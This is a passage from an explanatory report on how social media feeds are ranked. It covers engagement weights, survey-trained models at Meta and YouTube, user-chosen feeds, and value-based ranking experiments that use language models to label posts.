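People who do choose may also pick something familiar. In 2026 a personalised feed called For You became the most-liked custom feed on Bluesky. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign that the most popular feeds still reproduce centralised ranking. Personalised ranking is compatible with user choice, though. An outside developer built this feed, users chose it, and they can drop it without leaving the network.

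### Hostile and one-sided feeds

Users who can choose anything may choose feeds that confirm their opinions or make them angrier. One *Bonsai* participant asked for neutral and trustworthy sources, but added that a slight liberal bias was fine and conservative outlets were not. Others asked for less hostility, including one who wanted to avoid "outrage-farming content" and another who wanted no rude or polarising posts. The study can't show which kind of request would be more common among the public, because it had only fifteen participants, who had volunteered to try a feed-building tool.

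Engagement-based feeds can also be one-sided, even when nobody asked for that. Users who write down a rule can at least see the choice they are making. One participant said that implicit feeds always create an echo chamber, but that "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". That discomfort may make some people choose more carefully, but it won't stop anyone who wants a hostile feed.

A feed can also change without its users' consent. One maker told Zhou and colleagues about turning a joke feed into one about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that someone could secretly buy a popular feed and use it to push an agenda. Publishing each feed's rules would make such changes easier to spot but also let spammers see which keywords to use. Zhou and colleagues instead suggest showing users examples of posts that a feed includes and excludes.

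### What outsiders learn about users

Each time someone opens a custom feed, its operator learns which account made the request. Operators can also choose to receive data on likes, reposts, shares and other interactions, according to AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, the guide to the system Bluesky runs on. The developer of one feed-building tool told Zhou and colleagues that he would rather nobody collected this data, because he feared it would be used for personalised advertising.

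Holding the data back has also made it hard for outsiders to compete with Bluesky's own Discover feed, which has long had information on clicks and views that they lacked. One maker of a personalised feed said that access to the same data finally allowed "real recommendation work". Zhou and colleagues propose a compromise in which Bluesky would give feed makers anonymous totals, such as how many people clicked on a post or scrolled past it. The totals would help them improve a feed for its audience as a whole, but not tailor it to each person.

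The problem would be greater on Facebook, where many posts are visible only to friends. A middleware provider chosen by one user would need to read posts by friends who had never agreed to share them with it. A simple keyword feed on Bluesky avoids most of these problems because it uses only public posts and needs no record of what each person reads.

### Harm to other people

Choosing a feed mainly affects the person who chooses it. Someone targeted by abuse can keep it out of their own feed, but not out of the feeds of people who enjoy it. If a false rumour leads others to refuse a vaccine, a reader who chose their feed carefully can still be infected.

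A platform can let people choose any ranking and still remove threats and harassment before they reach any feed. This deals with posts that break the rules, but not with legal, permitted posts that are harmful in large numbers.

Supporters can also argue that a variety of feeds would change what people publish, because no single trick would work in all of them. But this would require far more people to switch feeds than do now. If 5% of a newspaper's readers move to feeds that ignore angry replies, the other 95% still use a feed that rewards angry replies.

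User choice may also affect who is legally responsible for harm. Hof (2026) reports in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* that a Frankfurt court held Meta liable for scam content in September 2026, but suggested that networks could keep their legal protection if they left users to select posts. The court had chronological feeds in mind and did not decide whether letting users choose an algorithm would also preserve that protection.

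## The case for better behavioural signals

If 95% of users keep the default feed, improving that feed will help more people than adding alternatives to it. Many people who have worked on ranking want to improve the default while still using software to predict which posts a person would value, since nobody can look through thousands of posts a day. They think platforms have been predicting the wrong things.

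Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Hendrix's interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024) that a click is ambiguous because the platform doesn't know what the person thought of the article afterwards. One solution is to ask some people what they thought and predict how everyone else would answer. Stray points out that this uses the same technology as predicting clicks.

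Supporters also hope companies will adopt these changes willingly. Chronological feeds usually reduce use, but a feed that disappoints people less often might bring them back more.

### From clicks to watch time

YouTube made an early change of this kind in 2012. Until then it had ranked videos to maximise clicks. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights, who clicks on one promising title after another and finds only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Each of those clicks counted as a success. YouTube therefore added *watch time*, the time a person spends watching a video, so that 20 minutes of highlights counted for more than a few seconds of talk. Views immediately fell by 20%, but retention rose in the long run, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

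People can also spend hours on videos they later regret watching. The engineer who wrote YouTube's account admits staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube changed its recommendations again in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judges from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up, staff from other platforms said more generally that actions requiring time, effort or intention tend to deserve more weight if the aim is retention. A long comment is worth more than a short one, and a repost with added text more than a bare repost. Bookmarking a post or following its author also counts for a lot. X's August weights, which gave a reply ten times the weight of a like, fit this pattern.

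### Meaningful social interactions

Effort shows that a person cared about a post, but not that they were glad to see it. Facebook ran into this problem in 2018, when it began favouring posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site, but cited research which had found that passively watching videos was worse for their wellbeing than interacting with others. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to show that the company was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017. Staff feared that users would eventually leave.

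Facebook measured its success with a points system:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. In the four-post example, raising the weight on replies from 10 to 30 would take the angry post's score from about three times that of the friend's photo to more than four and a half times.

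The change achieved several of Facebook's aims. In tests in August 2018, time on the site fell as expected, comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But publishers and politicians noticed that posts that were negative or started arguments now did well. The head of the media company BuzzFeed complained that a piece called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking it or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did not spread well. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

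Facebook's own experiments are better evidence than complaints from BuzzFeed, which had a commercial motive because it had lost traffic, or from political parties, which may prefer to blame Facebook for their own tactics. One part of the ranking formula promoted posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share again. Hagey and Horwitz report that reducing this effect for political and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it to other topics if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions (MSI).

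Many users told Facebook in summer 2018 that their feeds had got worse. But in an experiment that year, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A survey of 100,000 people found no effect on general wellbeing.

### Five likes for an angry face

Facebook made a similar mistake with its emoji reactions. Merrill and Oremus (2021) revealed in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017, "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" each counted as much as five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that a post must have made a stronger impression if a user took the extra step of choosing an emoji. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly objects to singling out anger, since all five reactions got the same weight. But the equal weighting was the problem, because it treated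 any strong feeling as a reason to show more of the same. Zuckerberg even encouraged users to press "angry" when they disliked something, although this would bring them more posts like it.

In 2018 Facebook cut the ranking weight of every emoji reaction to four times that of a like. Its data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. In 2020 the company cut the weight of every reaction again, to one and a half likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

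After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before. Activity may have held steady because angry reactions were rare. Merrill and Oremus cite a 2020 document that lists 429 million of them a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have been worth only about 3% as much as all the likes. They could still make a large difference to the few posts that attracted many of them.

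### Learning from dislikes

A like and an angry face both show some interest in a post. Platforms can also learn from actions that show a lack of interest, such as hiding a post or tapping "not interested". The previous section treated these buttons as controls for the person who presses them, but data from them can also train a model to predict what other people would dislike, including people who never press them. This partly makes up for how few people use the controls.

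Facebook tested such a model, called "p(dislike)", in 2022. It drew on quick negative signals such as taps on the X in the corner of each post. Cunningham and colleagues report how users' answers to survey questions about particular posts changed, compared with those of a control group:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The post was "worth your time" | +3.3% |
| It helped them understand political issues | +3.9% |
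| It led to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Viral inflammatory content in the feed | −8% to −10% |

Facebook judged the model by survey answers rather than by taps on the X, so the improvement suggests that these taps contain information about what people value, beyond predicting further taps.

Hendrix quotes Stray as saying that people use the X button considerably more than other controls because it is visible on every post. Facebook has since added similar buttons to its short videos. "Show Less" temporarily lowers a video's ranking score, according to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023). Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) describes a "Not Interested" button that is meant to help the system learn a user's tastes faster.

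Negative signals are open to abuse. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Twitter users reported or dismissed posts to help their own accounts or causes. If enough people do this together, they can bury a post that many others would like. Some platforms limit how much these signals can lower a post's score. Others have considered giving each user a trust score, which would help decide whether to demote a post immediately or send it to a human reviewer first.

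### Quality scores

Likes and dislikes are poor guides to whether a claim is true. Cunningham argues that engagement measures how appealing something is at first sight. This works well for jokes and pictures, which people can mostly judge immediately, but badly for news. YouTube points out that surveys have the same weakness, because someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

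For this reason, platforms also use quality scores. YouTube employs evaluators around the world, who rate videos using public guidelines. They consider, for example, the speaker's reputation and whether a video delivers what it promises. Doctors help with medical content. A model trained on these ratings then scores every video. YouTube promotes news and information videos with high scores and demotes "borderline" ones, which come close to breaking its rules. This demotion began in 2019 and cut the time US users spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to by 70%.

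Other scores don't require anyone to judge the content. Facebook has scored websites by how much traffic they get from elsewhere and by their position in the network of links between sites. Some platforms also look at whether a post appeals to a varied audience.

A quality score has little effect if the rest of the formula outweighs it. Facebook's systems could halve the ranking score of a post they identified as bad. The average post scored a few hundred, so halving its score usually pushed it far down the feed. But in 2019, according to Merrill and Oremus, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top. An upper limit on engagement scores would have made the demotion work.

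Platforms can also quickly change how much weight they give to quality. A few days after the US election in November 2020, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's ratings of news publishers. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that large outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but the company said it had always meant it to be temporary.

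Companies have been reluctant to rely on quality scores because they don't want to appear to take sides. Cunningham reports that in 2020 Facebook told engineers working on the feed to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to talk about user preferences instead. Some engineers also think it is paternalistic to overrule what users choose to click on.

YouTube questions whether low-quality videos are unusually engaging. It says flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than other videos. This is weak evidence, because YouTube limits how often it recommends such videos.

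### Predicting survey answers

A platform can use an item-level survey to ask users whether a post was any good. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) describes an early version. If most respondents said they would rather see another story than a viral hoax, Facebook showed the hoax lower in feeds.

Newer systems use a sample of survey answers to predict how each user would answer about any post. According to Meta, Facebook asks users whether a post was "worth your time" and uses their answers to find other worthwhile posts. YouTube asks people to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only those rated four or five towards what it calls "valued watchtime". Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop were using predicted survey answers.

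Surveys have an advantage over clicks because the platform decides whom to ask. A small group of heavy users produces much of the engagement on most platforms, but a random survey can include people who rarely engage. Survey answers are also harder for publishers to manipulate.

The four-post example shows how a predicted answer can change a feed. This time a reply has no more weight than a like, and the predicted chance that the user would call the post worth their time has a weight of 2. The new probabilities are also invented.

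| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(worth your time) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: friend's photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| B: angry political post | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| C: local newspaper's explainer | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.27 |
| D: cat clip | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.86 |

The newspaper's explainer scores 0.06 + 0.01 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.27, which moves it from last place to first. The angry post drops from first to last, and the order becomes C, A, D, B.

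This result depends on both changes. Lowering the weight on replies without adding the survey term would put the cat clip first and the explainer last. Adding the survey term but keeping the old weight of 10 on replies would leave the angry post on top, so a better signal may achieve little if a company leaves its other weights alone.

### A survey-trained model at Meta

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a working system for short videos. Every day, Facebook asks randomly selected viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model called User True Interest Survey (UTIS) learns to predict whether the answer will be favourable. Its inputs include predictions the main ranking model already makes about the user's actions, so it can learn which combinations of actions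 indicate real interest.

Facebook adds the UTIS prediction to its ranking formula, which modestly boosts videos that seem a good match for the user and demotes those that seem a poor match. It also uses the model at an earlier stage to find more videos that suit the user, because the formula can only promote videos that reach the ranking stage.

Facebook had previously used simpler rules to infer people's interests. When those rules identified a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for UTIS. UTIS also found 66.1% of the videos that users considered a match, up from 45.4% under the earlier rules.

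In a test on more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. This is the least surprising result, because the system chose videos for their predicted ratings. But total engagement also rose by 5.2%, and rule violations fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports better retention, without giving a figure. These are Meta's results for its own product, but they suggest that a platform can ask people about their interests without reducing their activity.

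Ranking posts by predicted survey answers can also reduce exposure to misinformation. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether users were predicted to say they were "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12%, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

### How to set the weights

In practice, staff set the weights by combining experiments and surveys with their own judgement. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) worked out what an ideal set of weights would look like. They consider three properties of each action: how well it indicates that the user values an item (value-faithfulness), how much the model's predictions would vary if it had learned from a different sample of data (noise), and how hard the action is for publishers to manipulate.

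In their model, two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed, and the user benefits if the better item wins. The best weight for the user is proportional to a simple ratio:

weight on an action ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction

Value-faithfulness here means how many percentage points more likely a user is to take an action on the better of two items than on the worse one. Suppose a user is 10 points more likely to like the better of two posts, and 40 points more likely to say in a survey that it was worth their time. If the model predicts both equally precisely, the survey answer should get four times the weight of the like. If its errors on survey answers are typically twice as large, their variance is four times as large, and the two weights should be equal. If the errors are three times as large, the survey answer should get less than half the weight of the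 like.

Platforms don't simply rank by the most meaningful signal, because they also need plenty of data to learn from. Likes are a cruder measure of value than survey answers, but there are billions of them. Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on their ratings, because viewing data were more plentiful.

Manipulation doesn't change which weights are best for the user in this model. Both producers put the same effort into getting clicks or comments, so their efforts cancel out and the better item is as likely to win as it would be without manipulation. The producers have still wasted their effort, so they would prefer more weight on actions that are hard to manipulate. They have little reason to manipulate a very noisy ranking, because chance mostly decides the winner, or a very precise one, because a little manipulation rarely changes the result.

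On real platforms, efforts to manipulate the ranking probably don't cancel out completely, because some publishers are more willing to manipulate it than others. Until 2020, a Facebook comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. A publisher that refused to use this tactic would lose its place to one that used it, and readers could end up with worse posts. Milli and colleagues also note that their result would change if some of the effort improved the item itself.

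They tested their formula on data about some 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They assumed that a "love" reaction shows a user valued a link, and judged the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. They calculated weights from one month's data in 2017 and used them to rank the next month's most-viewed links. The formula gave users more value than either weights that ignored noise or Facebook's own weights of one for a like and five for other reactions. It also selected less misinformation and better websites, although the calculation took neither into account.

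No users saw these rankings, and the result depends on treating "love" as a measure of value. The formula also put much of its weight on "wow", which Facebook's staff had found more often on toxic posts and misinformation. The test is therefore stronger evidence for taking noise into account than for any particular set of weights.

### Whether better feeds bring people back

Two experiments are the main evidence that ranking for quality increases engagement in the long run. In the Facebook test described earlier, users with fewer quality terms in their ranking formula were more active after a month but less active after two years. YouTube saw a similar pattern after demoting trashy, tabloid-style videos. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and overtaken a holdout group's within three months. YouTube itself mentions only the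 later gain, of 0.5% over two and a half months.

Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade people to accept a loss on their current metrics for a gain in two years.

In another, less encouraging experiment, Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be called bad. It then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted them. The feed contained less objectionable material, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried weaker demotions on a larger set of posts. This version left more objectionable material in the feed than the first but didn't reduce visits, and Facebook approved it, according to Roose and colleagues.

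These results are compatible because hostile posts don't always disappoint people the way clickbait does. Someone can enjoy a hostile political post and still think it's bad for the world, so removing it can take away something they wanted.

### Optimising for return visits

A platform that wants to retain users could try to optimise for retention directly. Some systems use reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to increase a reward over time, and base the reward on whether users come back. Another approach is to find a survey question whose answers predict return visits.

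In *Retentive Relevance*, a study at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected about 64,000 answers in 18 countries. A model based on users' past activity and other data predicted with 78% accuracy whether they would come back the next day. Adding their answers raised its accuracy to 83%. Asking instead whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

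They then trained a second model to predict how any user would answer about any video. The ranking system boosts a video if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 76% and demotes it if the chance is below 38%. Predictions between those thresholds are uncertain and have no effect.

In a two-week test, visits per user rose by 0.03%, but the margin of error was almost as large. Reports of bad content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" taps by 2.6%. The improvement in content is clearer than the gain in retention. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that neither next-day visits nor a two-week test can establish long-term value.

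Their findings seem to conflict with those for UTIS, which predicts whether a video matches someone's interests and reportedly improves retention. But both could be true, because a person's answer about one video may do little to help predict whether they return tomorrow, while choosing many better-matched videos could still make the whole feed more attractive.

### Weak predictions and sparse data

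Survey answers are hard to predict. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A model with that correlation explains about 4% of the variation in people's answers. If 40% of answers were favourable, such a model, when well calibrated, would give most posts between about a 30% and a 50% chance of a favourable answer, because it would rarely have enough information to support a prediction further from the average.

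The predictions in the four-post example ranged from 0.1 to 0.6, which is an optimistic spread. If each prediction were half as far from their average, the scores would be 1.10 for the friend's photo, 0.70 for the angry post, 1.05 for the explainer and 0.94 for the cat clip. The photo would overtake the explainer, though the angry post would still come last. Weak predictions can improve a feed on average even when they are wrong about many individual posts.

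The main difficulty with surveys is that they produce little data, since most people see few of them and skip many. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) proposes learning mainly from plentiful behaviour, such as clicks and skips, while keeping the ranking in line with a much smaller set of questionnaire answers. UTIS also relies heavily on behaviour to fill gaps in the survey data. Models of this kind may miss qualities that people notice but that don't affect what they click on or watch.

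People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Meta adjusts for this statistically, but still lists survey bias and users with little activity among the problems it has to solve. Cunningham and colleagues add that the same model can work better for some subjects, such as cats, than for others, such as politics, and that survey answers depend on how the platform words the question.

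### Retention remains the goal

More accurate predictions don't change what the company wants to achieve. Stray argues that retention is a rough measure of value, because someone who returns to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it. This is more convincing than treating a single click as approval. But people also return out of habit, and retention doesn't measure harm to other people.

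A company can also choose what its surveys ask, such as whether people were glad they had spent an evening on the app or whether they expected to come back. Meta's researchers found that the second kind of question predicted return visits better than asking whether a video was worth the user's time. Someone trying to cut down on short videos might truthfully answer that they were very likely to return, and the system would then show them more of the same.

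## The case for ranking by stated values

When a platform picks a survey question, it also picks an aim for its feed. Supporters of value-based ranking want platforms to choose such aims openly. A platform would name the values its feed should promote, give each one a weight, and rank posts by how well they express or serve those values.

Advocates of ranking by stated values argue mainly that every ranking already favours some values over others. Chronological order rewards frequent posting, and a formula that gives a reply ten times the weight of a like rewards posts that start arguments. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) describe the values in today's feeds as implicit and want to make them explicit and adjustable. People could then debate how much weight civility should get, without having to work out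 how the weight on replies affects civility.

Stray, Halevy and colleagues add in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) that a platform can't design a feed just by listing harms to avoid. A news service that excludes false stories still has to decide which true ones to show first.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) measured which values appear in X's For You feed. Pleasure and novelty were the strongest, and values focused on the self were on average more than twice as strong as values focused on other people. This fits the claim that engagement-based ranking favours some values but doesn't prove it, because the analysis had no unranked posts for comparison and people may simply post more about having fun.

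### Whose values

Users can choose the values used to rank their feeds, picking broad principles instead of topics or accounts. Someone who cares about tradition or nature can ask for more posts that express that value.

The values used for ranking can also come from a society. Most democracies want citizens to accept election results and settle disputes without violence, whatever an individual user enjoys reading. User choice does little about harms to people who never open the app, but ranking by such values could address them.

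A third source is an institution's mission. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform Educate Entertain...and Recommend* (2022) points out that editors have always made recommendations by choosing the front page or the prime-time programme. Public service broadcasters such as the BBC have a duty to inform and educate as well as entertain, so they have reason to rank programmes differently from Netflix.

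### Ranking by the user's own values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use a list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values researchers have tested in many countries. Its latest version has 19 values arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The circle has four broad groups:

| Group | Some of its values |
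|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, tolerance, concern for all people |
| Conservation | Tradition, security, obeying rules |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, wealth |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, novelty, pleasure |

The method has four steps:

1. A browser extension collects a few hundred posts from the user's For You feed on X.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, reads each post's text, images and links, together with definitions of the values and two posts that the researchers labelled by hand. It scores the post from 0 to 6 on all 19 values. A 0 means that the post doesn't express the value or contradicts it, and a 6 means that it expresses the value strongly.
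3. Each value gets a weight between −1 and 1. The user can set the weights with sliders, or the system can derive them from a questionnaire. It could also learn them from past behaviour, though the experiments didn't try this.
4. The system multiplies each label by its weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. Tied posts stay in X's order.

The formula is a weighted sum like the one in engagement-based ranking, but with value labels in place of predicted actions:

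score = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … + w₁₉ × v₁₉

Here each v is a post's label for one value, and each w is the weight on that value. A post that mildly expresses several values the user likes can therefore rank above one that strongly expresses a single value.

The labels below for the four-post example are invented. They run from 0 to 1 for simplicity and use names from Schwartz's earlier, shorter list of values. Benevolence means caring for people close to you, universalism means concern for everyone, and hedonism means pleasure. The user gives benevolence a weight of +1, power −1, and universalism and hedonism +0.5 each.

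| Post | Label | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: friend's photo | Benevolence 0.6 | +1 | 0.60 |
| B: angry political post | Power 0.6 | −1 | −0.60 |
| C: local newspaper's explainer | Universalism 0.7 | +0.5 | 0.35 |
| D: cat clip | Hedonism 0.8 | +0.5 | 0.40 |

The order is A, D, C, B. If the user raised the weight on universalism above about 0.57, the explainer would overtake the cat clip.

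A company that adopted this method would probably also keep engagement in the formula. Adding the original engagement scores (0.40, 1.30, 0.16 and 0.35) to the value scores gives 1.00 for the photo, 0.70 for the angry post, 0.51 for the explainer and 0.75 for the cat clip. The angry post moves up to third, and it would return to first if the company gave the value scores less than three-quarters of their current weight.

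### Whether people recognise the result

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could tell a value-ranked feed from X's own ranking. In the first experiment, 141 X users in the United States filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. Each then saw four pairs of unlabelled feeds, made from about 270 posts in their own For You feed. One feed in each pair showed the 20 posts that ranked highest on a value the person held strongly, and the other showed X's top 20. People correctly identified which feed contained more of that value 76.1% of the time. About 37% got all four right, compared with the 6% expected from guessing.

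Some values were much easier to recognise than others. People recognised feeds ranked by caring 89.7% of the time, feeds ranked by independence of action 62% of the time, and feeds ranked by avoiding upsetting others 47.1% of the time, which is no better than chance.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Some could move only one slider, others up to five, and one group could move all 19. They then had to pick out the feed of new posts built with their own settings. Those who had changed one value were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had changed several. Accuracy fell little further when people changed more than two or three values.

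These percentages overstate how often people recognised the feed, because someone who can't tell the feeds apart will still be right half the time. If everyone who was unsure guessed at random, people truly recognised the feed in about 45% of trials with one value and 23% with several. Feeds built on several values therefore reflect people's settings, but often not clearly enough for them to notice. Recognising a feed also doesn't mean preferring it, and each person used the system only once.

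Among the 47 people who could use every slider, 94% chose weights that correlated positively with their questionnaire answers, although the average correlation was a moderate 0.39. The new order of posts had almost nothing in common with X's ranking. Posts about the welfare of others rose far more than posts about status or success.

### Turning a survey scale into a ranking rule

Jia and colleagues start from a society's values instead. Their method, which they call a *societal objective function*, turns something that social scientists already measure in people into a score for posts.

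They chose a scale of anti-democratic attitudes from a large political science study. The scale covers eight attitudes: hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between parties, distrust of people in general, reluctance to mix with the other side, and biased judgement of political facts.

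The original scale asks people about themselves, so the researchers wrote a guide for judging how much a post would promote each attitude in its readers. For hostility to the other party, a coder looks for name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post gets 1 point if it has neither, 2 if it has one and 3 if it has both. The eight ratings add up to between 8 and 24.

Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts this way and agreed closely. The team then rewrote the guide as instructions for GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. On 200 posts that it hadn't used to refine the instructions, the model's totals correlated at 0.75 with the researchers'. A feed can then put the posts with the highest totals at the bottom. But this rule doesn't help rank most posts. A friend's photo and a cat clip would probably both score 8, so a platform would need other criteria to rank them.

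### What the democratic feed achieved

To test the effect on readers, Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to different versions of a mock feed or to no feed at all. Each feed contained 60 real political posts. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how hostility differed from that of people whose feed ranked posts by their number of likes, comments, shares and other reactions.

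| Feed | Difference in hostility |
|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | −4.97 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced by others | −4.48 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | −3.21 (not significant) |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | −0.95 (not significant) |
| Chronological order | −4.82 |
| No feed | −8.07 |

Moving anti-democratic posts to the bottom of the feed reduced hostility without lowering people's satisfaction or the time they spent on it. Warnings worked less well, and people saw them as a threat to free speech. A second experiment, with 558 people, used GPT-4's ratings to re-rank the feed. Hostility averaged 69.3 with the re-ranked feed and 74.8 with the engagement feed, about the same difference as in the first experiment.

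But chronological order did just as well. The experiment is good evidence against putting the most popular political posts first, but it gives no reason to prefer the democratic feed to a chronological one. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. The reduction in hostility came mainly from people with weak party loyalties.

The effect was probably larger in the mock feed than it would be in a real one, because the mock feed was entirely political and people gave their ratings straight after reading it. Political posts make up only a few per cent of a typical feed, so tests on working platforms are a better guide to what such a ranking would achieve there.

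### A public broadcaster's values

Swedish Radio, Sweden's national public broadcaster, has used a ranking based on its own values for years. The head of its project, Zachrison (2020), in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*, explains how it works. Before a story goes out, a news editor rates three things:

- **Size:** whether the story is light, standard, large or extraordinary.
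- **Public service values:** for example, whether it covers a neglected community, was recorded on location, or includes the voices of people affected.
- **Life span:** whether it will date quickly, like traffic news, or stay relevant, like an investigation.

The system turns these ratings into a score, which determines the story's place on websites and in the app's playlists. The score starts to fall as soon as the story is published. An important story might begin with 25 points and lead the page, but a new, average story can overtake it a couple of hours later.

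All 26 local stations began using the system in September 2020, which saved their editors from reordering stories by hand all day. Editors can still change the order, as Zachrison says in Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison* ("Five questions for Olle Zachrison"). The broadcaster was still using the three ratings in 2024, according to The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024).

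The ratings vary less than the system's designers hoped. Local editors rated most stories "standard", so the system had little to distinguish them by. Other broadcasters find it hard to put their values into software. *Diversity of What?* (2024) reports that public service media often have a duty to offer diverse content, but that few have managed to build diversity into their recommendations as more than a technical measure.

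Swedish Radio can rely on editors because it produces only hundreds of stories a day. A news exchange between European public broadcasters receives about 2,000 a day, so its Public Service Algorithm uses language models to rate each article for in-depth analysis, diversity, relevance across borders, and whether it looks ahead to solutions. According to a guide on yepnews.eu, the ratings help editors find stories worth promoting.

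*Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) compared eight language models with 27 editors on 30 articles. The two best models each picked four of the editors' top five articles, while three others each picked only two. The models came closest to the editors on in-depth analysis. They had more trouble with diversity and looking ahead, on which the editors also agreed less with each other. For diversity, one strict editor's scores averaged 0.18 and a lenient editor's averaged 3.2. The test shows that the idea is workable, but 30 articles are too few to show how often it would go wrong across thousands of stories.

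### From a value to a measure

Every system that ranks by stated values has to turn a broad value into something a computer can score. Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, Google, Spotify or the BBC, describe how a large company might do this. In their example, a news service wants to help readers understand several political perspectives by recommending more diverse articles.

The team first checks whether the plan could backfire, since some people react badly to opposing views. It then describes what it wants, such as a set of articles with constructive contributions from different sides. Human raters judge examples against this description, and a model learns to predict their judgements. Next, the team compares designs, such as a change to the ranking or a box of related articles, and builds the most promising one. It tests this design on a small group of users and, if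 engagement falls, argues for it with colleagues. After launch, the team limits how far later changes may reduce diversity and keeps checking whether readers have become more tolerant.

The example also shows a limit of formulas that score one post at a time. Diversity is a property of a set of articles, so a single article cannot have a diversity score in this sense. The team would have to score entire lists, which takes more computing power.

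A good measure must be valid, meaning it captures the value in question, and reliable, meaning repeated measurements agree. Jia and colleagues' two coders agreed closely, but they had written the coding guide themselves, so their agreement doesn't show that the guide captures what is bad for democracy. Stray and colleagues add that the people affected by a measure need to accept it as legitimate. Two measures may predict the same outcome equally well, yet people may trust only the one they helped design. In one project, donors, drivers and food banks helped write the ranking formula for a service that distributes surplus food.

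### How well a model can label values

People often disagree about which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X on Schwartz's 19 values. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. Most raters would say it expresses equality, but they disagreed about whether it also expresses humility. On average, two people's ratings of the same post correlated at only 0.20, even after training. This measure is strict, because two people who each see a faint trace of a different value count as disagreeing.

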